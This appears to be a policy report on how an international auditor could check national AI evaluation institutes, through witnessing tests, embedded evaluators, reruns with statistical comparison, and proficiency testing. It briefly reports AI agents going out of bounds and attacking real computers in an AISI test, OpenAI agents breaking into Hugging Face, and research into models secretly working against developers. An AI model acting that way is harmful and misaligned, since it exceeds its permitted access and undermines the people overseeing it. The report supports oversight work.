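The auditor should choose which tests to watch, and choose late. Suppose an institute has registered 20 tests for a new model and prepared four of them badly. An auditor who watches three at random has a 51 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the bad ones, but the chance may be zero if the institute picks the three. Watching six at random raises the chance to 79 per cent.

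Visiting at short notice is difficult when observers need visas, security clearance and a flight. The auditor could instead send observers for the whole test period and tell the institute each morning which test they will attend.

During the test, the observer needs the evaluation logs as the software writes them. The first hour is especially useful because faults in the set-up tend to appear early. At Norland, she would soon notice the cut-off outputs. If she mentions them, the institute will fix the fault, and the auditor will never learn whether the staff would have noticed it. She should write it down, wait until the team has signed its result, and then raise it before the verdict goes to whoever decides on the release. She should speak up immediately, however, if there is danger, such as an agent starting to attack real computers, as happened at the UK's AISI in July.

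She should also question staff whom she chooses herself. She should ask the engineer who stopped the work, rather than the director, "Why did you stop trying new settings on Thursday?" The engineers should be able to answer without a manager in the room or a summary going to the manager afterwards.

Before leaving, the observer writes her own account of the scores, the settings and anything the team left unresolved. When the institute's final report arrives weeks later, the auditor compares the two. Rounding and corrected marking errors will explain some differences, but a missing run or a conclusion that has become milder since the team last discussed it will be harder to explain.

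### What an observer misses

People work better when someone is watching. Srigley and colleagues (2014) put electronic counters on hand-sanitiser dispensers in a Canadian hospital and found that staff used the dispensers within sight of a hygiene auditor more than twice as often as those out of sight. Testers who know that an observer is coming will likewise read more transcripts and try more settings than usual.

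An auditor can check whether a team tests differently when observed by comparing watched tests with unwatched ones. If the team tried 14 settings with the observer present but usually tries four, the auditor learns more from that difference than from the rest of the visit. Better still, the institute could send the auditor all its logs live, so that its staff never know which run someone is reading. The auditor would still miss anything the staff don't log, such as a phone call from the ministry.

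Long agent tests can involve more text than an observer can read. At a normal reading speed, 50 million tokens would take a person about 2,500 hours, more than a working year, although some of that text may be material the model reads repeatedly. An observer can watch a few of the runs, but she will often miss rare events. In AISI's July test, agents went out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs. Someone who had watched five complete runs at random would have had a 65 per cent chance of seeing none of the ten.

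Observers can have software flag suspicious moments and then read those, but an investigation at OpenAI this summer shows the limits of this approach. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, went in to find out why. They were first given two days on site and eventually got six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) (the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI). The researchers had so much to read that they delegated much of it to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An observer who relies on such software can't certify that nothing happened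 in the parts she skipped.

The most serious limit of witnessing is that the observer doesn't see how the test was chosen. A government that wants a favorable verdict can have its institute choose a test on which the model is bound to look harmless, then run it flawlessly while the observer watches competent people follow a sensible protocol. The registered protocol doesn't help, because it records the chosen test but not the alternatives.

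The auditor should therefore ask for the tests that the institute considered and rejected, with any trial results. It can also bring a few sealed tasks whose difficulty it knows from other teams' results, and have the institute run them alongside its own. If the model does well on the sealed tasks and badly on the institute's, the institute should explain the difference. But if the institute chose its tests informally, it may have no list of the ones it rejected. Each use of the sealed tasks also risks a leak, because any country that sees them could pass them on, and they cover only the skills that the auditor thought to test. Somebody would have to rerun the evaluation to find out what harder tests would have shown for all the skills it covered.

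### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest thing to witnessing in AI today happens inside the developers' own companies. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to bringing in outside evaluators and giving them access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

So far, Anthropic has gone further. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions,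 which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted content.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for its evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators examine a narrow question and need approval to publish.

OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it had chosen METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for bad behaviour in one very large training run. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which is the closest of the four jobs to an international auditor's. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

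Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says plainly that its access is not "employee-level". The terms of the two companies' arrangements differ a lot:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Not fixed in the announcement | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Most internal systems | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
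| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | People OpenAI has approved | People OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions | OpenAI may request redactions | OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it but isn't on the approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that nobody has access to the company's internal messages either. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak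 to other employees, according to an NPR story reposted by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

OpenAI's programme is useful, but it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. The company chooses the subject and approves the people its assessors may question, the two things an observer most needs to control. Transluce can at least tell readers what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

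METR published its first results from deep access to Anthropic on 5 November. Co-founder Sam McCandlish explains in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that they come from a separate study that began before the September commitment. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with internal data and staff interviews. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

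METR also disagreed publicly with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders could hardly have made that judgement from public documents, so the access was useful.

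METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details could help other companies go faster. That may well be right, but readers can't check the redacted evidence, so they have to trust both METR's judgement and Anthropic's honesty about why it cut the text.

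Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, while admitting that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal authority, yet they can still fail to follow up on problems they know about. The OCC, an American bank regulator, had examiners inside Wells Fargo while the bank's staff opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The OCC's own 2017 review found that its examiners had known in 2010 of 700 whistleblower cases about sales practices and hadn't followed them up properly.

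### Watching a government instead of a company

An international auditor would be watching people who judge a model, so it would need less training data than METR and more draft reports, minutes and messages from ministers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a similar "auditor of auditors" that could revoke the accreditation of private auditors of AI companies. They model it on the American body that inspects accounting firms. That body has a government above it to enforce its decisions, but an international auditor would have no such authority above the governments it inspects.

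Getting access would also be harder. A developer can admit METR by signing a contract, but witnessing a national test requires the consent of the national evaluator, the developer whose model is being tested, and possibly the developer's home government. Washington's reported request in September to keep new models from AISI suggests how easily a home government could refuse. Countries would have to settle the right to observe when they joined the certification scheme, because nobody will negotiate it in the two weeks before a release.

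Government staff would take a bigger risk than company staff by speaking freely. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, others at the company will have noticed them. A civil servant who tells a foreign observer about a minister's phone call could face prosecution as well as dismissal. The agreement with each country would have to protect such conversations explicitly, and even then some staff wouldn't trust the protection.

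Unlike METR, which can only publish and complain, the auditor could refuse to certify a country that kept its observers out. Under the 2023 proposal, that country would then lose trade. The threat works only if the other members would carry it out against a large economy.

The two kinds of observer could also help each other. A team inside the developer can see which version of the model the company gave to the national evaluator, how many tokens the evaluator used, and which version went on sale. If the team's contract allowed it to share this information, the auditor could confirm the model's identity and look for missing runs without waiting for cryptography to improve. The contracts that developers have described so far don't mention a duty to share it with an outside auditor.

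## Rerunning tests on a sample of models

A national evaluator can reach the wrong verdict even if it keeps complete files, employs good engineers and works carefully in front of an observer. The most direct way for the international auditor to find out is to test the same model again and compare the scores. A rerun takes more time, money and cooperation than reading files or watching a test, so the auditor could do only a few.

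### Repeating a test and testing afresh

The auditor can repeat the evaluation by its original protocol, with the same tasks, tools, prompts and limits, or test the same skill with its own set-up and as much elicitation as a strong team would do. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (Angermeir, Amougou et al., 2025) draws on the computing profession's terms for this distinction. A result is reproducible if another group can get it with the original team's materials, and replicable if the group can get it with materials it developed independently.

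The two methods catch different faults:

| What went wrong | Repeat by the original protocol | Fresh test |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reported a false score | The score differs from the report | The score may differ, but the auditor can't tell why |
| The scoring program rejects correct answers | Same wrong score, if the auditor reuses the program | Higher score |
| The software cuts off tool outputs, as at Norland | Same low score | Higher score |
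| The institute reported its weaker set-up, as in Sudmark | Same low score | Higher score |

A repeat would therefore clear both of these invented institutes, each of which reported six successes out of fifty.

The auditor should still start with the repeat. A government can't easily object to its own method, so it would struggle to explain away a different score. If the scores match, the auditor can change the set-up one element at a time. It might raise Norland's step limit and get nine successes, then stop the software cutting off outputs and get 24. The institute would then know what to fix.

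### Why a higher score is better evidence than a lower one

A model rarely solves a hard task by accident, but it can fail one for many reasons unrelated to its ability. If the auditor's fresh test gives 27 successes, the model can solve those 27 tasks, even if people dispute the auditor's methods. If the test gives only three, the model may be weaker than the institute believed, or the auditor's engineers may have set up the test badly.

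CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark run by researchers at Princeton University, shows that a higher score on a rerun can be conclusive evidence that the first test underestimated a model. Agents must reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The Princeton team tested Claude Opus 4.5 with its own standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The model scored 42 per cent, according to the leaderboard page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then submitted a scaffold built on the company's coding tool, and the score rose to 78 per cent (*Claude Code*). The team also corrected a few grading errors by hand and declared the benchmark solved (*CORE-Bench Hard*). Kirgis and colleagues report that overly strict grading had led to a 17 per cent underestimate of the model. Carlini's employer benefits from a high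 score, but that hardly matters because anyone with the logs can check whether the agent did the work.

A lower score is much harder to interpret. In October 2024 Anthropic claimed that its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The research institute Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55 per cent, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI suspected that a difference in settings explained the gap but couldn't identify it, because evaluators often don't report their prompts and sampling settings. The ten-point gap doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerated or that Epoch AI tested badly.

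If a model scores higher on the rerun, the auditor should read the logs of the new successes for cheating, find out whether the answers have become public since the first test, and confirm that the developer hasn't improved the model in the meantime. If the auditor gets past safeguards that an institute called strong, the institute was wrong, but a failed attack doesn't prove the institute right, because the auditor may not have tried hard enough.

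Sometimes an evaluator has a reason to exaggerate a danger, for example when it tests a foreign rival's model. The auditor would then look for a lower score, but would first have to show that its own set-up was at least as good as the evaluator's.

### Choosing which evaluations to rerun

Suppose an institute has completed N evaluations, k of them are defective, and the auditor draws n at random. The chance of drawing at least one defective evaluation is

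1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only sound evaluations. With 20 evaluations, four of them defective, and five reruns, there are 15,504 possible samples. Of these, 4,368 contain none of the defective evaluations, so the chance of drawing at least one is about 72 per cent.

The auditor may also rerun a defective evaluation without noticing the defect. If each rerun of a defective evaluation has only a 50 per cent chance of revealing the defect, the chance of finding at least one defect in five reruns falls from 72 to 43 per cent. Doing ten reruns would raise it to 69 per cent, which is still lower than the chance with five reruns that always reveal a defect. An auditor with a limited budget may therefore do better to improve each rerun than to do more of them.

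Five clean reruns would be a weak basis for a certificate. The auditor could conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only that no more than eight of the 20 evaluations were defective. A government may also need only one lenient verdict, for its most valuable company, and a random sample of five would miss that one three times out of four.

The auditor should therefore choose some evaluations by risk. These could include a verdict on a company in which the government has a stake, a score that was still rising when the test reached its token limit, and a test that the developer gave the institute very little time to run. The auditor should also consider how much harm a mistake could do. An error about a model whose weights anyone can download is worse than one about a model that the developer can withdraw.

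As with test logs, the auditor needs to choose some reruns at random, so that it can estimate how common faults are and the institute can't predict which cases it will check. A reform of pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat also used random rechecks. With five reruns, the auditor might pick three by risk and two at random, and it should report the two groups separately. It should draw from a list of every evaluation the institute started, including those it abandoned.

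### Telling a real difference from chance

Suppose the institute reports that a model solved 20 of 100 tasks, and in the auditor's rerun it solves 35 of 100 different tasks of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to compare two such scores. The standard error of the difference combines the uncertainty in both:

√(0.20 × 0.80/100 + 0.35 × 0.65/100) ≈ 0.062

The 95 per cent interval for the 15-point difference, 1.96 standard errors either side, is about 3 to 27 points. It excludes zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but the true gap could be small or very large.

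By the Wilson method, the institute's score has an interval of 13 to 29 per cent and the auditor's has one of 26 to 45 per cent. Comparing these intervals would be misleading, because they overlap and the auditor might dismiss a real difference. ISED treats overlap as a sign that two scores may not really differ. That is a reasonable warning to readers, but the auditor should calculate the interval for the difference itself.

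If each team had used only 40 tasks and got the same percentages, the interval would run from about −4 to 34 points. Because it includes zero, the auditor couldn't rule out chance. Nor could it tell the institute that its score had held up, because the data would also fit a gap of 30 points. To confirm a score, the auditor should decide beforehand how large a gap it will tolerate, then check that the whole interval fits inside that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such preset limits to compare versions of a model. Even if both teams scored exactly 35 per cent, each would need about 175 separate tasks for the interval to fit within ten points of zero.

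The calculation changes if the auditor reuses the institute's tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) illustrates why with two exam candidates. A ten-point gap between them is stronger evidence that one is better if they took the same exam, because neither could have had an easier one. The formula for separate tasks doesn't account for this, so it usually makes the interval too wide.

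A paired analysis looks at the result for each task. Tasks that both runs solved, or both failed, contribute nothing to the gap. Suppose the auditor's run solves 18 tasks that the institute's run failed, and fails three that the institute's run solved. The difference is still 15 points, but the standard error is now

√(18 + 3 − (18 − 3)²/100) / 100 ≈ 0.043

Comparing the two runs task by task narrows the interval to about 7 to 23 points. To do this, the auditor needs the institute's result for every task, because the totals don't show where the runs disagreed. The auditor should also add some new tasks, since the institute may have tuned its settings to the old ones.

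Both formulas assume that the tasks are independent. Ten tasks on the same simulated network are related, and treating them as independent can make the standard error far too small. Miller found that correcting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. If an auditor used a standard error half its proper size, two identical evaluations would appear to differ about a third of the time.

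The auditor can guard against this by running the original protocol twice and comparing the two scores. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. The auditor should also allow for the number of comparisons it makes. If it reruns five sound evaluations, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23 per cent.

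### Keeping the model and the test

The auditor often won't have everything it needs for a rerun. Angermeir and colleagues started with 85 research papers from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and only 18 of those came with code and data that looked complete. When five researchers tried to run the 18 experiments, they found 13 unsuitable. They couldn't fully reproduce any of the remaining five, although two seemed partly reproducible. A government institute should keep better records than the average academic team, but an auditor can confirm this only by trying to use them.

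The test environment is the easier part to save. The institute can archive the simulated networks, the software packages and the exact version of the test code. It should freeze the task list too. NIST notes that its testing centre expanded a set of questions on Chinese political censorship between two reports, so the scores on those questions aren't directly comparable. Because of infrastructure trouble, OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If the institute has kept its task-level results, the auditor can at least compare results on the tasks that both teams ran. Tasks that need the live internet are harder to preserve, since websites change and someone may have posted the answers.

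With a closed model, the auditor depends on the developer to keep the version that the institute tested. This may be a pre-release version with the safeguards off, which the developer has no commercial reason to keep. Storing the weights costs little, but the developer would also have to set aside expensive hardware to run them. Voluntary commitments do little to secure this access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework at 25 per cent on third-party replication, because OpenAI promised to work with outside testers only if it judged deeper testing necessary. An international agreement would have to require developers to keep each tested version for a fixed period, perhaps two years.

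A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) followed several GPT models for 18 months and found large shifts in their accuracy at predicting the properties of materials. The largest came within a day, when OpenAI changed the service behind one model in November 2024. OpenAI supplies a "system fingerprint" that can alert users to such changes. But *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) points out that users can't go back to an earlier fingerprint, so an auditor who learned that a model had changed still couldn't test the old version.

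The same model weights can get different scores when a different company serves them. Epoch AI ran several open models through different providers and found that some providers cut answers short, some allowed less text than they advertised, and one ignored the setting for reasoning effort. The developer MiniMax reports a gap of 23 percentage points between its own interface and a standard one on a customer service test. An auditor who used the wrong interface could get a much lower score than the institute did and wrongly suspect it of exaggerating. The auditor should record how the institute accessed the model and access it the same way.

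The computing itself may be cheap, as it was for AISI's long hacking runs, and better elicitation doesn't always cost more. The Princeton run that scored 78 per cent cost $87, about half the $169 spent on the run that scored 42 per cent.

Skilled staff are more expensive. Two engineers on AISI's top salary for non-senior staff would cost about £24,000 a month before overheads, or £120,000 for five month-long reruns. Writing new tasks for a fresh test could add months of work. To rerun a study of human uplift, the auditor would have to recruit new volunteers, so reanalysing the original data would usually make more sense. Dangerous tasks also need a secure place to run.

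### What second evaluators have found

On simple tests, second evaluators usually get about the same score as the developer. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight leading models with scores from its own runs. The published scores ranged from 2.7 points below Epoch AI's to 2.8 points above, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The published score for Mistral's model came from another tester, whose result the company had endorsed.

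This is good evidence against large-scale invention of scores, but Epoch AI's uncertainty of 2 to 3 points per model could hide smaller exaggerations. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, but six or more would be higher by chance about 14 per cent of the time, so this isn't much reason for suspicion. GPQA Diamond is also one of the easiest tests to repeat, because its questions are public and models answer them without tools.

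Agents are much harder to test consistently. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold altered results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and up to 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking. Two competent teams could easily differ by that much without either making a mistake. Most tests of dangerous hacking skills use agents, so the close agreement on GPQA Diamond is a poor guide to how closely the results of those tests would match if they were rerun.

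Open-weight models are the easiest to rerun, because an auditor can download the exact weights, keep them indefinitely and run them on its own machines. The American centre, then called CAISI, did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI used the developer's recommended settings and first reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond result, to rule out faults in its setup. It then ran nine benchmarks of its own choosing, two of them with non-public questions.

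On the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, its model was roughly level with American models released about two months earlier, but on CAISI's selection it was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's scores may have been accurate, but it had reported tests on which its model did well, so repeating only those tests would have confirmed its account.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made the Chinese model look bad. But the model's lower score may be due to poor elicitation. CAISI limited it to 1 million tokens on the hacking tasks, weighted by type of token, and half that on SWE-bench Verified. AISI has used 50 million tokens on its own hacking tasks. The American models had the same limits and scaffold, which makes the comparison fairer, but a single scaffold may suit some models better than others. CAISI also has instructions to represent American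 interests abroad, so a finding that a Chinese rival lags behind isn't inconvenient for it. Since the weights are public, anyone who doubts the result can try to get a higher score.

Reproducing the GPQA Diamond score was a sensible but limited check. It showed that the model was answering short questions properly, but not that the command line worked or that the agent had enough steps. Norland could have passed the same check and still cut off its agent's outputs.

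CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed the same approach with another Chinese model. CAISI ran a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users, and reproduced two of Z.ai's results to check that the compression did little harm. Z.ai recommended a short prompt that mainly told the model how to lay out its answer. Without it, scores on three mathematics tests were 5 to 10 per cent lower, so an honest rerun would have disagreed with the original results if its protocol had left out the prompt.

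Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI tested the model's software engineering with a private test of translating programs between programming languages, and it scored significantly below even the older Opus 4.6. Again, the developer and the second evaluator used different tests, so the gap doesn't show that Z.ai misreported anything.

In all these cases, the second evaluator checked the work of a developer or a research team. None reran the tests behind a national evaluator's verdict on a closed model before its release, as an international auditor would have to do.

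### Judging an old result by the methods of its time

Elicitation methods keep improving, so a rerun two years later may well give a higher score even if the institute did everything right. An auditor who blamed the institute for the whole difference would be faulting it for not using methods that hadn't been invented yet.

The Princeton case shows how hard it can be to judge whether a team should have used a different scaffold. Anthropic's coding tool was already available when the team tested Opus 4.5, so in principle the team could have used it. But the previous model, Opus 4.1, had scored 42 per cent with the tool and 51 per cent with the Princeton scaffold, so a reasonable team might have concluded that its own scaffold was good enough. Using the same scaffold for every model also makes the models easier to compare, but a safety test needs to find the most that each model can do.

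A test can also turn out to be faulty after it has been used. Epoch AI found errors in about 40 per cent of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath, its advanced mathematics benchmark, and now adjusts the old scores. An institute that relied on the first version would have reported scores that were too low. The auditor should correct those scores but not treat the error as a sign of incompetence unless the institute had ignored warnings.

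To work out what was achievable at the time, the auditor could run the model with the institute's original set-up, with the best methods available on the date of the verdict, and with the best methods available today. Suppose these give 6, 24 and 33 successes out of 50 at Norland, where 20 successes would class the model as dangerous. The institute could then have found most of the ability it missed with the methods of its day, and its verdict was probably wrong even then. If the second score were 12, the institute would still have missed something, but its verdict would have been defensible at the time. With only 50 tasks, the auditor should be cautious about any second score close to 20.

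The middle run is the difficult one because the auditor can restrict its engineers to software, guidance and research published before the verdict, but can't make them forget which tricks later turned out to work. The auditor can reduce this benefit of hindsight by choosing engineers who haven't seen the modern result, and by making them choose settings with a fixed rule on a separate set of tasks. The engineers should also have only the time and access that the institute had. If the developer gave Norland ten days, three months of testing will show what the model could do without showing what Norland could have found.

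A better solution would be for the auditor to archive the best available scaffolds, recommended token budgets and written guidance every three months, with a date on each. A later rerun would then start from a record of what competent teams were using at the time, rather than from memory. The auditor could also rerun a few evaluations within weeks of the verdict, before the methods have changed.

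The institute's own logs are also useful evidence, because they were written without hindsight. If they show that scores were still rising when the budget ran out, or that the agent repeatedly reported missing output, the institute had a reason to look further at the time. It would have a much weaker excuse for not doing so than a team whose scores had levelled off and whose tools all worked.

The cause of a low score matters for judging the institute, but people who rely on its verdict also need to know whether the model is dangerous now. If a model crosses the threshold when tested with today's methods, attackers can use those methods too. The auditor should report the new score to whoever can restrict the model, even if it finds the institute did nothing wrong.

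## Comparing national testers on the same model

A rerun checks one institute's work on one model. The auditor could instead give the same model to many institutes at once and compare each institute's score with a reference value. This is called a proficiency test, and laboratories that measure lead in water or alcohol in blood take such tests routinely. National AI testers have run joint exercises that look similar, but they did so to improve their methods and did not grade the participants.

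### Scoring a laboratory

ISO/IEC 17043 is the international standard for organisations that run proficiency tests. In a typical round, the organiser prepares a batch of water with a little lead in it, checks that all the bottles are alike, and sends one to each laboratory. The laboratories measure the lead by their usual methods and report by a deadline. The organiser then gives each result x a score:

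z = (x − reference value) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the spread the organiser expects among competent laboratories. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score between 2 and 3 in either direction is questionable, and a score of 3 or more in either direction is unsatisfactory. If the results of competent laboratories follow a normal distribution with the expected spread, about one in 20 will be more than 2 from zero by chance, but only about one in 370 more than 3.

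Suppose a reference model solves 30 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, and an institute reports 17 per cent. Its score is

z = (17 − 30) / 5 = −2.6

The result is questionable, so the institute should look for a fault in its work. Under ISO 13528, the companion standard on statistics, two questionable scores in successive rounds count as seriously as one unsatisfactory score.

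The grade depends heavily on the standard deviation. If the organiser had chosen 4 points instead of 5, the same result would score −3.25 and be unsatisfactory. The organiser may also be unsure of the reference value. If that has an uncertainty of 4 points, ISO 13528 allows the organiser to include it:

z′ = (17 − 30) / √(5² + 4²) ≈ −2.0

The institute's result would then be borderline satisfactory. An auditor should therefore set both numbers before seeing any scores, or a government with a bad grade will dispute them.

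Test items are easier to prepare for AI than for chemistry, because copies of a model's weights are identical and don't degrade in transit. But a score far above the reference value may mean that an institute elicited abilities the organiser missed, whereas a chemistry laboratory that reports too much lead has made a mistake. The organiser should read that institute's logs and, if the model didn't cheat, raise the reference value for everyone.

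### Three joint exercises

The members of what is now NAAIMES have tested models together three times:

| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, autumn 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading, questions in 14 languages |
| Languages, early 2025 | Singapore, with repeats by Australia and Japan; UK for hacking | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts; hacking tasks |
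| Agents, mid-2025 | Singapore; UK, EU and Australia for hacking | Four unnamed models | Data leaks and fraud in nine languages; 119 hacking tasks |

The pilot came closest to a proficiency test, because three institutes ran the same model on the same questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the results on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The model scored 96.4 per cent in the American test, 94.8 in the British and 89.9 in the Singaporean. The teams then shared their code and logs, and found that the gap came from token limits and how the software extracted the model's answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

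If the American score were the reference and the standard deviation were 2 points, Singapore's first result would have scored −3.25 and its corrected one −0.1. Joint debugging was sensible in an exercise about methods, but in an examination it would have turned a fail into a pass. The case also shows that a capable team can make a mistake like Norland's on a test that was already easy for the model.

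On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which the text doesn't answer some of the questions, the gap was wider, though nobody had made a mistake. The model scored 73.3 in Britain's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the US's. The American team had asked the model to reason before answering and had spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones.

For the second exercise, the institutes agreed on the prompts for the hacking tests at the start. This saved time but removed the chance to see how well each institute would have elicited the model on its own. Singapore tested all ten languages, and most other members translated prompts and marked answers. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 per cent. Australia and Japan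 repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests with the same settings to check whether a different computing environment changed the results.

The third exercise tested agents. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) dates the exercise's publication to July 2025. Nine members took part, not including the US. Singapore ran the main tests on leaks and fraud, so these again provide little evidence about how the other institutes test. The larger of the two agents behaved safely in 33 to 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14 to 35 per cent. Two language models and people in each country marked the logs. The models disagreed with the people in roughly a quarter of cases and were usually more lenient.

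*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that human annotators also sometimes disagreed with one another, with some forcing a pass or a fail onto unclear cases that others marked as not applicable. An auditor could test marking separately by sending every institute the same hundred logs to mark. That would be far cheaper than having each institute run an agent, and it would show whether a low score came from poor elicitation or harsh marking.

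On the hacking tasks, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the same baseline tests, and then each changed different settings, such as the token limit, the tools or the randomness of the answers. Their statistical model of the results includes terms for these settings but not for which institute ran the test. That was reasonable in a study of settings, but an examiner would care most about a term for the institute.

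The published accounts of this exercise also contradict each other. Seah and colleagues found that Model E did worse as randomness increased and that Model F was unaffected. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, has the two models the other way round. The slip does little harm because both models are anonymous, but it could be serious in a verdict on two named models.

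### Singapore and Korea test the same agents

The most informative comparison between two institutes came later, when Singapore and South Korea studied whether agents leak private data while doing ordinary office work. In one scenario, an agent prepares welcome emails for new staff from files that also contain their predecessors' passwords and health details. A run counts as a full success only if the agent completes the whole task correctly and mishandles no data.

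Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports results from the Singaporean and Korean institutes, which agreed on 11 scenarios and three models. Each institute ran every scenario ten times on each model, using its own software. Singapore recorded full success for the best model in 43 of 109 runs (39 per cent), and Korea in 9 of 110 (8 per cent). The institutes attribute the gap to differences in set-up and scaffolding.

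Both institutes ranked the three models in the same order, so either one's results would have been enough to choose the best model. But a rule that accepted any model with at least 20 per cent full success would have passed this model in Singapore and failed it in Korea. National verdicts usually depend on such thresholds, so institutes that agree on rankings can still reach different verdicts.

The institutes then refined the exercise and repeated it with 12 scenarios and a different set of models. Each wrote half of the scenarios and ran all of them. They shared the marking criteria, and used the same language model to mark the runs and to play the part of the human user. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, report these rates of full success:

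| Model | Scenarios written by | Singapore's runs (%) | Korea's runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Singapore | 16.7 | 15.0 |
| B | Singapore | 58.3 | 35.0 |
| C | Singapore | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| A | Korea | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| B | Korea | 36.4 | 31.7 |
| C | Korea | 19.2 | 18.3 |

Five of the six gaps are below 5 points, but the improvement can't all be credited to better coordination, since the models and scenarios had changed too. The sixth gap, for Model B on Singapore's scenarios, is larger. The institutes agreed almost perfectly about safety there, with the model handling the data safely in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's. They differed on whether it had finished the job, which it did in 35 runs in Singapore and 21 in Korea. With only six scenarios, chance may explain part of the gap.

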